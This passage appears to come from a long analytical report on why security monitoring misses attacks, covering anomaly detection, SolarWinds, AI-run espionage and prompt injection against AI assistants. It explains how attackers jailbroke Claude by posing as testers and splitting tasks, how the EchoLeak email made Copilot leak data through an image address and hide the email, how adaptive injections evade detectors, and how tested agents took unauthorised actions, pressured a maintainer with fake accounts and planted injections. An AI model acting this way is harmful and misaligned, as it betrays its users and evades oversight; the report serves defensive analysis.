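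A public collection like SigmaHQ is a good place to study this, since companies keep their own rules secret. Its history shows who changed a rule, when, and sometimes why. The rules in the study also check one record at a time, so you can tell which records a rule matches from its text alone. Many companies and products take rules from SigmaHQ, so they inherit exclusions for software they may never have installed.

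The collection doesn't show which rules any of those companies runs. A company might remove the inherited exclusions or add hundreds of its own, and Dhananjeyan and Kumaran observed no live alerts or attacks. They also can't tell which exclusions are mistakes, because that depends on whether the excluded activity is harmless on a particular network. As evidence from practice, they cite interviews by Vermeer and colleagues with 17 professionals at security service providers, who described routinely adding exclusions and seldom revisiting them. A team that tunes its rules to one network might well accumulate exclusions faster than SigmaHQ does, but the study doesn't establish this.

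Better rules can prevent some false alarms. *Ruling the Unruly* proposes design principles for network rules and reports that they reduced workload at a live operations centre while maintaining coverage. This works where the records contain something that distinguishes an attack from benign activity, but for many benign triggers they don't.

### From Denning's assumption to Sommer and Paxson's objections

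Anomaly detection seems to offer a way around all this, since nobody has to maintain a rule for each attack.

Anomaly detection is almost as old as intrusion detection. In 1980 James Anderson suggested that an intruder using someone else's account might reveal himself by logging in at odd hours or reading abnormal amounts of data, as Axelsson recounts. Dorothy Denning generalised this in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She assumed that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves using the system abnormally, so abnormal use should reveal security violations. Her model keeps statistical profiles of normal behaviour and checks new activity against them. SRI, an American research institute, later built NIDES, which kept such profiles for individual users and also contained rules for known types of intrusion. Designers were therefore combining rules and anomaly detection long before today's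 SIEMs.

Denning's assumption can fail because an attack looks normal. Yang and colleagues could compare 11 successful attacks with alerts. Network alerts missed four of them, and in all four the attacker had taken over an existing user's account. The centre's researchers often log in from other countries, so a login from an unfamiliar network is weak evidence of a stolen account. In two of the four cases, the users themselves noticed the attack. These alerts came from rules, so an anomaly detector might have caught the attacks, but the most obvious anomaly was no help. The AI assistant that opens hundreds of documents every morning is a similar case, because a detector that learns from its records would treat this as normal.

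The assumption can also fail in the other direction, because harmless activity is often unusual. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made this point as part of a wider criticism in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They had noticed that researchers published a great deal about machine-learning anomaly detection, but the people who ran real networks hardly used it.

Their first explanation is that an anomaly detector has no training examples of the attacks it is supposed to find. Machine learning is good at sorting things into categories for which it has examples, and a spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary email. An anomaly detector learns only what normal activity looks like and treats everything else as suspect. This works in what computer scientists call a closed world, where the examples cover every normal case. A company's network is not a closed world, because staff join, software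 changes, and an office may send ten times its usual traffic when somebody moves a video archive.

They also point out that errors do far more harm here than in most uses of machine learning. If an online shop recommends the wrong book, the customer ignores it, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. A detector therefore needs an extremely low error rate, and Axelsson's calculation shows roughly how low.

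Even when a detector correctly flags unusual activity, the analyst still has to find out what happened and whether it matters. Sommer and Paxson call this problem the semantic gap. If a detector reports that a laptop's traffic was unusual on Friday afternoon, the employee might have been stealing the customer database or backing it up. An alert from the certutil rule at least includes the program's name, the option and the suspected technique, so the analyst knows where to begin.

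For these reasons they think machine learning suits variants of known attacks better than wholly new ones. A developer with samples of both an attack and normal traffic can train an ordinary classifier, which learns the features that separate the two and can recognise a new version of the attack that shares most of them. This could be very useful against the kind of intruder that Hutchins and colleagues described, who returns with the same exploit in new packaging. But it gives up the main attraction of anomaly detection, which was that it didn't need examples of an attack.

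Sommer and Paxson advised designers to begin with a threat model and look for a narrow class of activity, not to abandon anomaly detection. This is good advice, and it shows that the method doesn't remove the need to foresee attacks. Somebody has to choose which records the detector learns from and which features it compares. If nobody collects the text that an AI assistant reads, no detector can flag anything unusual in it.

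### What recent evaluations show

These objections are 16 years old, and better methods might overcome the difficulties they describe. Defenders of anomaly detection have some evidence from live networks. Yang and colleagues gave each computer at the Illinois centre a daily score based on how rare its combination of alerts was. They had the data to check three successful attacks, and all three were among the outliers. The method looks only at alerts that rules have already raised, so it doesn't have to judge millions of raw records. Three attacks are too few to show how well it would work in daily use.

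Roelofs (2024) tested a related idea, a model that combined many weak alerts into stronger ones, at a company with more than 50,000 employees. The model found all 592 attacks with only two false positives, which is much better than one might expect from Axelsson's calculation. However, the developers produced this result themselves, and the 592 can include only attacks that somebody had identified.

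Most of the research uses public datasets, and many of the newer detectors work on provenance graphs. These are maps of which program started which other program, opened which file or contacted which address. The detector learns the usual patterns and raises an alarm on parts of the graph that depart from them. Several of these detectors have near-perfect published scores, but recent re-examinations have found serious problems with how researchers calculated them.

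*Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) audited the code of nine detectors. One of them, ThreaTrace, had a precision of 93.8% on a standard dataset. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, which Axelsson writes as P(I|A). But ThreaTrace's scoring method gives credit for whole neighbourhoods of the graph, which turned 994 alarms into 12,847 correct detections. Only seven of the 994 alarms fell on an item that ThreaTrace's own list labels as part of an attack, or nine using another team's list. The lists may be incomplete, so some of the other alarms could have been useful, but an analyst who expected 94 real alarms in every hundred would have been badly misled.

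Four of the nine had used the test data's labels, which mark the attacks, to choose the final model or the alarm threshold. A company can't do this because it doesn't know which of next month's records will come from attacks. When Moon and colleagues removed this advantage from one group of detectors, the scores fell by 0.16 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes a similar fault in tests on network traffic, where carelessly dividing the data lets information from the test set leak into training.

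Thresholds cause problems even without such mistakes. A common choice is the highest score the detector gave anything during a normal period. If that period contains N items and normal activity doesn't change, each new harmless item exceeds the threshold with probability 1/(N+1). The length of the normal period therefore determines the false alarm rate, even if nobody intended it to. When Moon and colleagues gave one detector a smaller sample of the same normal day, its median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464.

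A detector's precision also depends on the base rate in the test data. On one computer in ATLASv2, a public dataset of attacks on Windows computers, 161 of the 7,712 processes (running programs) are attack processes. A detector that caught all of them, with a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, would raise 161 real alarms and about eight false ones, a precision of roughly 95%. At Axelsson's base rate, its precision would be 2%.

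Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, ran a stricter comparison. They used four datasets from an exercise by DARPA, the American defence research agency, and made every choice about the models without using data from the test period. They also compared the models with a very simple detector, which lists all the program names and file paths seen in training and raises an alarm on any program that isn't on the list.

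The list matched, beat or came close to the learned detectors on the main measures of performance at a fixed threshold. On F1, which falls with both missed attack processes and false alarms, it came first on all four datasets. It still wasn't good, since on one dataset only 3 in 1,000 of its alarms were real. Guerra and colleagues use the list to show that a detector can score well on these datasets without having learned anything about behaviour. They don't recommend it as a defence, because it can't detect an attacker who misuses a program already on the list, as BabyShark did with certutil.

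Their results also illustrate Axelsson's point. On one dataset, a detector called Magic scored a randomly chosen attack process higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.7% of the time. Yet at its alarm threshold, it caught almost none of the attacks. There were so many harmless processes that even the small share with high scores pushed the attacks out of the top of the ranking.

Some of the results are more favourable to anomaly detection. Velox, a fairly simple learned detector, averaged 88% precision on one of the four datasets, with hardly any false alarms. It found only a few of the attack processes, though that may be enough for an analyst to start from. Bilot and colleagues, who built Velox, had reported in 2025 that it matched or beat more complicated systems on many DARPA datasets. On the other three datasets in this stricter comparison, its precision was only 14% on one and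 almost zero on the other two.

The most encouraging result came from Theia, the dataset with the fullest records, where 87% of the relevant fields, such as the command line and the file path, were filled in, compared with 24% to 53% in the others. On Theia, a richer model that Guerra and colleagues built reached a precision of about 60%, though this varied a lot between training runs. The simple list had a precision of 18% and over 20 times the false alarm rate. The datasets differ in other ways too, so the fuller records may not be the whole explanation. But the result suggests that some anomaly detectors perform poorly because of what companies record, and that better telemetry could help them more than a better model.

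Language models are another kind of detector. They can read a command line, they know a good deal about how attacks work, and they don't need a period of attack-free records from the same computers. *HIDBench* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on records from staged attacks. On an earlier DARPA collection, where the attacks stood out clearly, precision averaged 89% and the false alarm rate was 0.008%. On a later, noisier one, precision fell to 61% and the false alarm rate rose to 0.128%. For comparison, *HIDBench* quotes the average precision of two learned detectors, which fell from 66% on the earlier collection to 43% on the later one for Orthrus, and from 85% to 12% for Velox. The set-ups differ too much for a strict ranking, but the language models were clearly competitive.

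Their precision would probably be lower in daily use, because Sun and colleagues centered each test window on a known attack, whereas most hours on a real network contain no attack. As a rough comparison, Axelsson's million records would produce about 80 and 1,280 false alarms at the two false alarm rates, against 20 records from intrusions. False alarms also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 raised few, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 4.5% of the harmless items in one test. Newer models may do better.

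It's also unclear how far such a test applies to attacks that nobody has foreseen. A language model's knowledge of attacks comes from what people have written about them, so it may miss some of the same attacks as a rule writer who has read the same reports. But it can reason about a combination of events that matches no rule. In the attacks where Sun and colleagues examined one model's reasoning, the model drew more of its evidence from context than from obviously suspicious files and addresses.

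Sun and colleagues conclude that current language models are better suited to sorting and investigating alerts than to being the primary detector. In that role, they could reduce the number of real alerts that tired analysts dismiss, but they would miss any attack that raised no alert.

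## Why missed attacks seldom correct the threat model

Detection tends to improve most against attacks that companies already detect. When analysts detect an attack, they find out how it worked and often publish the details, which makes the next attack of that kind easier to catch. But usually nobody investigates an attack that raises no alert, so MITRE has no report to catalogue, rule writers have nothing to copy, and the same method will probably work again.

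### Reported attacks and true numbers

For any kind of attack, on average,

$$\text{observed attacks} = \text{true attacks} \times \text{chance of detection}$$

In an invented example, criminals carry out 100 break-ins by guessing passwords and 100 thefts through AI assistants in one year. Companies detect 80 of the break-ins and 2 of the thefts, and only those appear in the year's reports. A security manager who reads the reports would think that password guessing was 40 times as common as theft through AI assistants. If she divided the 40-hour week of someone who writes detection rules in the same proportion, the thefts would get about one hour. If the other 39 hours raised the detection rate for break-ins to 90%, the next year's reports would show 90 break-ins and 2 thefts.

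An analyst could correct the number of reported attacks of each type by dividing it by the detection rate, but she doesn't know that rate because measuring it requires counting undetected attacks. Two reports would be expected from 100 thefts with a 2% chance of detection, 2,000 with a 0.1% chance, or two that were certain to be detected. A single company learns even less, because if it suffers five thefts in a year, each with a 2% chance of detection, there is a 90% chance (0.98⁵) that it detects none of them.

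The example is somewhat too pessimistic, because an intruder who gets in by an unfamiliar method may still set off a rule at a later step. Investigators can then work backwards and discover the method. This probably corrects more threat models than anything else, but it works best on long intrusions. An AI assistant that sends out one spreadsheet gives investigators much less to start from.

### Herley's argument about necessary measures

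Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that no observation can show that a protective measure is unnecessary, even if a company goes without it for years and comes to no harm. If so, watching what happens cannot settle what a threat model needs.

Calling a security measure necessary, such as long passwords, means that every system that will avoid bad outcomes uses it. A single system that is secure without the measure would refute this. But nobody can ever observe that a system is secure, because that would require knowing that it will avoid bad outcomes indefinitely. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This doesn't refute the claim that such passwords are insecure, since somebody might guess his password tomorrow.

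By contrast, one successful attack on a system that uses a measure refutes the claim that the measure is sufficient. Evidence can therefore justify adding measures but never removing them, which Herley calls a ratchet. He applies the same reasoning to lists of security goals, including those from threat modelling. If an attacker succeeds with a method that the list left out, designers learn that the list was insufficient and can add to it, but nothing they observe could show that a goal was unnecessary.

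Claims that a measure merely improves security are often no easier to test. If companies with and without the measure do equally well, its supporters can say that the attack it is meant to stop hasn't come yet. Herley compares such measures to lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers unless the ship sinks. He proposes stating in advance the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference, so that a test under those conditions could prove the claim wrong.

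The proof assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it happens. That is reasonable for an emptied bank account but much less so for espionage, because a stolen document is usually still in its folder afterwards. When nobody notices the theft, even the claim that the existing defences are sufficient goes unrefuted, so the threat model doesn't get the one kind of correction that Herley thinks observation can provide.

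A lack of known incidents therefore doesn't show that a company's AI assistant is safe, but it doesn't prove that the company has a blind spot either. If incidents and their absence both counted as confirmation of a blind spot, no observation could count against the claim, and neither result would give the company more reason to believe it.

A lack of alerts can be evidence, though not proof, that no attacks occurred, and its strength depends on the chance of detection. If a company detects 80% of some kind of attack, the chance of missing five in a row is about 0.03%, so a year without alerts is strong evidence that there weren't five. At a detection rate of 2%, it is almost no evidence. To tell whether its detection rate is high or low, the company needs information that doesn't come from its own alerts.

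### Outsiders, old records and simulated attacks

Some of that information comes from other people. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers break-ins that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated for its customers in 2025. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in 14%. In ransomware cases the attackers' share was 44%, because they have to contact the victim to collect a ransom. A ransomware attack can therefore lead a company to correct its threat model even if its tools missed every step of the attack.

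The share of intrusions that organisations found themselves had been 43% a year earlier. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes the rise as a sign that they are getting better at seeing what happens on their own networks. That may be right, but the figure counts only intrusions that somebody discovered, so it would also rise if outsiders discovered fewer, even if no company's detection had improved.

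Mandiant also reports dwell time, which is how long intruders were in a network before anyone discovered them. The median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs under false identities. A summary on longform.social gives the median as nine days when organisations found the intrusion themselves and 25 when an outsider told them.

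These medians leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered yet, so the typical intruder may well stay longer than 14 days. A rise in the median isn't necessarily bad news, since it could also result from companies getting better at finding old intrusions. Mandiant attributes the increase mainly to the number of espionage and IT worker cases. It also judges that 2025 was not the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and says that the vast majority of successful intrusions still come from basic human and systemic failures. That is a good reason to keep fixing those failures, but Mandiant can't know how many attacks on AI systems never reached an investigator.

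Companies can also search old records once they know what to look for. For example, Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, looked for past zero-day attacks, which exploit a software flaw before it is publicly disclosed. The antivirus company Symantec had recorded the programs downloaded on 11 million computers, whether or not the programs seemed harmful at the time. Bilge and Dumitras took flaws that had since become public, collected the digital fingerprints of malicious files that exploited them, and searched the download records for those fingerprints. If a file appeared in the records before the flaw was disclosed, it was part of a zero-day attack.

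"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study of zero-day attacks, found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which were not previously known as zero-days. The attacks lasted 312 days on average and up to 30 months. But the search missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had reported. Some were attacks on websites, which leave no downloaded program, and many used files that changed with every copy and so had no constant fingerprint.

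This kind of search works only after somebody has discovered the method, so it can show that a known method is older than people thought but can't find one that is still unknown. The results also partly support concentrating on known threats, because attacks on these flaws increased by a factor of 2 to 100,000 after disclosure. Part of that increase may come from a change in what was measured, since Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections after it.

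To learn from a missed attack, a company also needs records of it. BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that gives attackers a hidden way in, and they often install it on network devices that can't run EDR. Mandiant reports that intrusions using it lasted 393 days on average. Many companies delete logs after 90 days, so by the time they learn what to search for, they have usually deleted the records of how the intruder got in.

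Simulated attacks avoid these problems because the testers know how many attacks they carried out. Suppose they stage 50 thefts through a company's AI assistant and the company detects one. The estimated detection rate is 2%, so the two reported thefts in the invented example would suggest about 100 real ones. But with only 50 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 0.05% to 11%, so the two reports could represent anywhere from about 20 to about 4,000 thefts.

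A staged attack also meets Herley's demand for conditions stated in advance. If a vendor says its product detects a certain attack, the company can carry out that attack to check. Mandiant, which sells such tests, recommends them, and its testers now include prompt injection. But testers can only stage attacks that somebody has thought of, and real attackers may be more careful or patient than the testers.

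### SolarWinds

In the SolarWinds compromise, the attackers reached their victims through updates to Orion, the company's software for managing networks. SolarWinds signs each update digitally so that a customer's computer can check that it came from SolarWinds and that nobody has altered it since signing. But the attackers added their backdoor just before this step, as Zero Day's *Research Uncovers New Command Servers Used in SolarWinds Campaign* explains, so the harmful updates had genuine signatures.

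The most detailed account of who noticed what is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Amended Complaint* (2024), from its lawsuit over what SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, had told investors. A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024 (Downes, Friedlander and colleagues, 2024, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*), so the details are allegations. SolarWinds' own account, *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, does agree with much of the outline.

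SolarWinds dates the earliest suspicious activity on its systems to September 2019, but the complaint says the attackers got in that January, using stolen login details and a device the company didn't manage. In the autumn they put harmless code into Orion to see whether anyone would notice, and nobody did. They began adding the backdoor on 20 February 2020. According to the complaint, nearly 18,000 customers received it, and the attackers then targeted about 100 of them for further attacks.

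Some people did see signs of this. In June 2020 a US government agency told SolarWinds that a trial copy of Orion was contacting websites for no known reason. (Testimony in the complaint suggests that the agency was the Department of Justice.) SolarWinds, the agency and two security companies investigated but didn't find the cause. One employee worried in a message that "there are other cases like this but unnoticed". Brown called the incident "very concerning", but the company gave it the lowest score on its incident scale, and he didn't tell the chief executive about it.

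In October, according to the complaint, a security company reported that Orion had downloaded a malicious file. (SolarWinds dates this second report to November.) Employees recognised the similarity to the agency's case but again didn't find the backdoor.

The agency had a record of the strange traffic, somebody noticed it, and several organisations looked into it. They failed because they couldn't explain what they saw. This failure most resembles a dismissed alert. The two reports look like obvious warnings in hindsight, but at the time SolarWinds was also dealing with so many other flaws in Orion that its engineers couldn't keep up.

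FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim, discovered the SolarWinds attack. Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network* describes intruders who were active for a few hours and then stayed away for as long as a week. In late November FireEye received an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone for login codes. According to testimony to Congress in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (2021), such alerts are common when popular new phones come out. FireEye checked anyway and found that the employee had not registered the phone.

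More than 100 FireEye employees then worked on the case almost around the clock. Dark Reading's *Mandia Alerted NSA on FireEye's SolarWinds Breach* (2021) reports that the company told the National Security Agency just before Thanksgiving. FireEye announced the break-in on 8 December, still not knowing how the attackers had got in. After following almost every other lead, its investigators took the SolarWinds software apart and found the backdoor. FireEye informed SolarWinds on 12 December. The next day, it published signs of the attack for other organisations to look for.

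The alert that exposed the attack was about a new phone on an employee's account, not about software updates. Adding a phone is a familiar trick, and a busier team could reasonably have closed the alert as a false alarm. Few companies could have done the work that followed. Mandia says that the other victims did not know about the break-ins until the authorities or a business partner told them.

The Washington Times (2021) reported Senator Mark Warner's complaint that neither the government's expensive cyber defences nor anyone else had detected the attack before FireEye did. Even if this is accurate, it needs qualifying, because a government agency had noticed the traffic six months earlier.

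An antivirus exemption may also have helped the attackers. Krebs on Security (2020) found a support page on which SolarWinds warned that its products might not work properly unless customers exempted the products' folders from antivirus scans. The exemption probably made little difference before December, because antivirus companies did not yet have a pattern for the backdoor. Once they had one, customers with the exemption could still have missed the backdoor.

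### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic found that attackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations. That November, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company attributed the attacks to a group working for the Chinese state. The group had about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

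Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It searched the targets' networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. The human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps. They got around Claude's training by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences, and by dividing the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate on their own.

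Anthropic says it eventually detected the campaign because the activity was sustained. It doesn't say when the campaign began, so the time to discovery is unknown. Over the ten days after detection, it banned the accounts it identified, informed the authorities and notified affected organisations. It confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

Anthropic drew all this from its records of how people used Claude, and it acknowledges that it sees nothing else. The company doesn't say in its report whether any of the targets had already noticed something. Some may have, because the attackers relied mainly on freely available tools that defenders know well, such as network scanners and password crackers. At its busiest, the operation also made several requests a second, which no human intruder could do. The case is therefore poor evidence that ordinary security tools miss attacks run by AI.

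It is no better as evidence that those tools work. Most of the targets apparently escaped a break-in, but good detection is only one possible reason. Their software may have had no flaw that Claude could exploit, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. To find out why the attacks failed, somebody would have to compare Anthropic's records with the targets' logs and alerts from the same days.

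Anthropic could see the campaign because the attackers used a model on its servers. If they had run a downloaded model on their own computers, no supplier would have had records of it. Earlier campaigns of this kind could have gone unreported for that reason, so the word "reported" in the title matters.

Anthropic used what it had learned to improve its detection, so it should now be more likely to notice similar campaigns. Its later misuse report, published in September 2026, covers dozens of groups. More attackers may have started using Claude by then, or Anthropic may have become better at finding them, but readers can't tell which from the number of groups in its reports.

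## Hidden instructions carried out with valid permissions

When an AI assistant reads a clerk's email and acts through the clerk's account, an outsider can email instructions that the assistant may follow. The logs then show a valid account doing things it has permission to do. Enterprise security tools can miss this because their designers usually assume that the text of an email is data, which may fool the person who reads it but can't make a computer do anything unless it comes with a malicious file or link. They also assume that an approved account acts for its owner, so if the clerk's account opens a file, the clerk wanted to open it.

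### Prompt injection

A language model takes its input as one long text. For an office assistant, the text includes the supplier's standing instructions, the employee's request, and any emails and documents the software has fetched. Developers can mark the passages that come from outside and train the model to ignore instructions in them. But the model still bases its response on the whole text, so an instruction in an email can influence the response.

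Sometimes the attacker is the user, who types instructions to get around the supplier's rules. Companies have more reason to worry about indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider leaves instructions where the model will later read them. *AI agents are exposing a security gap* (RK, 2026) mentions PDFs, email signatures and product reviews as possible places. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a 2023 demonstration by Greshake and colleagues in which hidden text on a web page caused a chatbot to override its own rules.

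SQL injection also turns data into commands. Developers can largely prevent it by sending the command and the data to the database separately, which works because a database command has a strict format. Reddy and Gujral point out that natural language has no such format, so a program can't reliably separate the instructions in an email from the rest of the text. A sentence such as "please send the latest figures to the auditors" could be information, a request to the recipient or an attack on the assistant.

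### The confused deputy

The problem is older than language models. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable programs) on a commercial computer that many customers shared. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging information. The compiler also had permission to write in a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. One customer named a file in that folder that happened to hold the billing records, and the compiler overwrote it. The computer allowed this because the compiler had permission to change the billing records, even though the customer did not.

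Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. It had authority from both the customer and the computer's operators, and it could not specify which it was using for which file.

An AI assistant can also be a confused deputy, because it can read the recipient's files, which the sender of an email can't. The researchers who found the EchoLeak flaw made this point about Microsoft's assistant. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes them as saying that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data.

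Hardy's case has a fairly clean solution. The customer can pass the compiler a permission along with the file name, and the compiler uses only that permission when it writes the debugging information. This is harder with an assistant, because the software would have to trace each action to the passage of input that led to it, and a language model doesn't produce a reliable record of that.

### EchoLeak

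Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that works in programs such as Outlook, Word and Teams. In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, showed that a single email could make Copilot send an employee's confidential data to an outsider. The team reported the flaw privately to Microsoft, which deployed a fix on its own servers in May. Both companies disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public record of the flaw, lists Microsoft's severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database's score of 7.5. The scores differ partly because Microsoft judged that the flaw let an attacker reach beyond the vulnerable program.

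The attack starts with an external email that contains only text, so a mail filter finds no malware. Microsoft had a detector for prompt injection, but it let the email through because the researchers had worded it as ordinary business correspondence.

Nothing more happens until the employee asks Copilot about a subject the email mentions. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives leave of absence as an example. Copilot searches the employee's mail and files for relevant passages, finds the attacker's email and adds it to the model's input. The employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, which is why the researchers called the attack "zero-click".

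The model's input now contains both the company's information and the attacker's instructions to pick out the most sensitive details. Copilot can read whatever the employee can read, so it needs no further permission.

Copilot puts the stolen details in the web address of an outside image and includes that address in its answer. The program that displays the answer automatically tries to load the image, which sends the details to the attacker. Microsoft had safeguards that should have removed the address or blocked the request. The researchers found a way past the first, and got past the second by sending the request through a Microsoft service on the approved list. The email also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen nothing unusual except perhaps a broken image.

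Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real victim. The US agency CISA recorded "Exploitation: none" on 14 June 2025, according to GCVE. Microsoft also said that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak was "weaponized", which is a misleading word for a researchers' demonstration.

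This is reassuring only to the extent that somebody would have noticed a theft. Microsoft runs Copilot's servers, so it was better placed to check than its customers. A customer with the usual security tools would have had very little evidence of a theft.

### What the usual tools would have recorded

Because there is no known victim whose logs could be examined, the table is inferred from what each kind of tool normally records.

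| Stage | Mail filtering | Endpoint detection | Data loss prevention | Identity logs | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | Sender, recipient and subject; no malware to match | A mail program running normally | Nothing, because it checks outgoing content | Nothing, because the attacker never logs in | Unmatched |
| Copilot retrieves the email | Nothing new | A browser or Office program running normally | Nothing | The employee's usual login | Unrecorded |
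| Copilot reads internal data | Nothing | No change | Nothing, because no data has left yet | The same login, with valid permissions | Reading unmatched if the document store logs it; reason unrecorded |
| The image request carries data out | Nothing, because Copilot sends no email | At most, a connection to a Microsoft address | Usually nothing; possibly an alert if it reads web addresses | Nothing new | Unmatched, or dismissed if there is an alert |

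None of the four tools records the most important event, which is an outsider's text entering the model's input. The email stays in the mailbox, so an investigator who already suspected it could read it. But the mail log wouldn't show that Copilot had read the message, and the employee might never have opened it.

Better detection rules would hardly help when Copilot reads internal files, because any rule that flags the opening of many documents would soon need an exception for Copilot.

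Data loss prevention has the best chance of raising an alert when the data leaves. To do so, it would have to inspect encrypted web traffic, read the addresses of images as well as the contents of uploads, and recognise the stolen details. A credit card number might match a pattern, but the name of a planned acquisition probably wouldn't. Even if an alert were raised, the analyst would see an employee's browser requesting an image from Microsoft, and might reasonably close the case.

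Some companies could find more in the assistant's own records, but many don't have complete ones. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). Even a complete list of actions might leave out the text that prompted them.

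### Injection detectors against attackers who adapt

One remedy is a better detector, which would flag the attacker's email before the model reads it. Several detectors are on the market, and some do well in published tests. But many of these tests use a fixed collection of injections, so the attacker can't adapt to the detector. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), for example, says that its attackers receive no feedback and don't change their inputs. Such a test measures how well a detector recognises the kinds of attack its testers have collected, but not how well it catches new kinds, which are a familiar weakness of detection rules.

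In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested adaptive attacks, in which a program wrote an injection, received the detector's score, changed the wording and tried again. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four detectors and 71% of the time against the fourth. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks by Zhan and colleagues got past each of eight published defences more than half the time.

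A criminal wouldn't normally see the scores from a company's detector, so these rates are probably too high for an attacker without them. But only one of the four detectors was proprietary. An attacker could test emails on a private copy of any of the other three until one passed, and then send it.

Many of the successful injections looked like routine office instructions, such as a note about company policy. Nasr and colleagues explain that a detector can't flag these without also flagging many more harmless texts. Because almost all email is harmless, even a low error rate produces many false alarms. If a company receives 10,000 emails a day and its detector wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, the detector will raise about 500 false alarms a day, even though there may be no attacks that day.

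*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) tested another kind of detector, which looks at a model's internal activity instead of the wording of the email. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it caught every plain injection on one small model. When an attacker with full access to the model tuned the injections to evade it, it caught only 48%. The tuning barely affected a separate detector that reads text, whose detection rate fell from 62.5% to 60%. This suggests that a company could benefit from using two very different detectors. But Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of detectors, and conclude that detectors are useful mainly against unsophisticated attacks.

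Checking the model's output may work better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an attacking program that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that worked was a filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user received it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The attacks targeted a few secrets planted by the testers, which are much easier to check for than anything confidential in a whole company's files. Still, ordinary code doesn't follow instructions hidden in the text it checks. The same reasoning supports designs that separate untrusted text from actions, though *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes their strength against a strong adaptive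 attacker as unknown.

How often hidden instructions succeed also depends on the model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid this from the user in its final answer. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

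The contestants could see the agent's conversation in advance and knew which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound for a single message, not an estimate of how often real attacks happen. But an attacker can send more than one message. If each of 200 emails had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 63%. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since an assistant that ignores one email will probably ignore a near copy, but a low success rate per message still gives less protection than it seems to.

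### Agents that exceed their task

An agent can also misuse its access without an outside attacker. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, saw this happen in July 2026. It had run a hacking challenge on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

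In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The agent also tried to leave hidden instructions where other people's AI tools might read and follow them, which was a confirmed attempt at prompt injection on the real internet. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm and says there is no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

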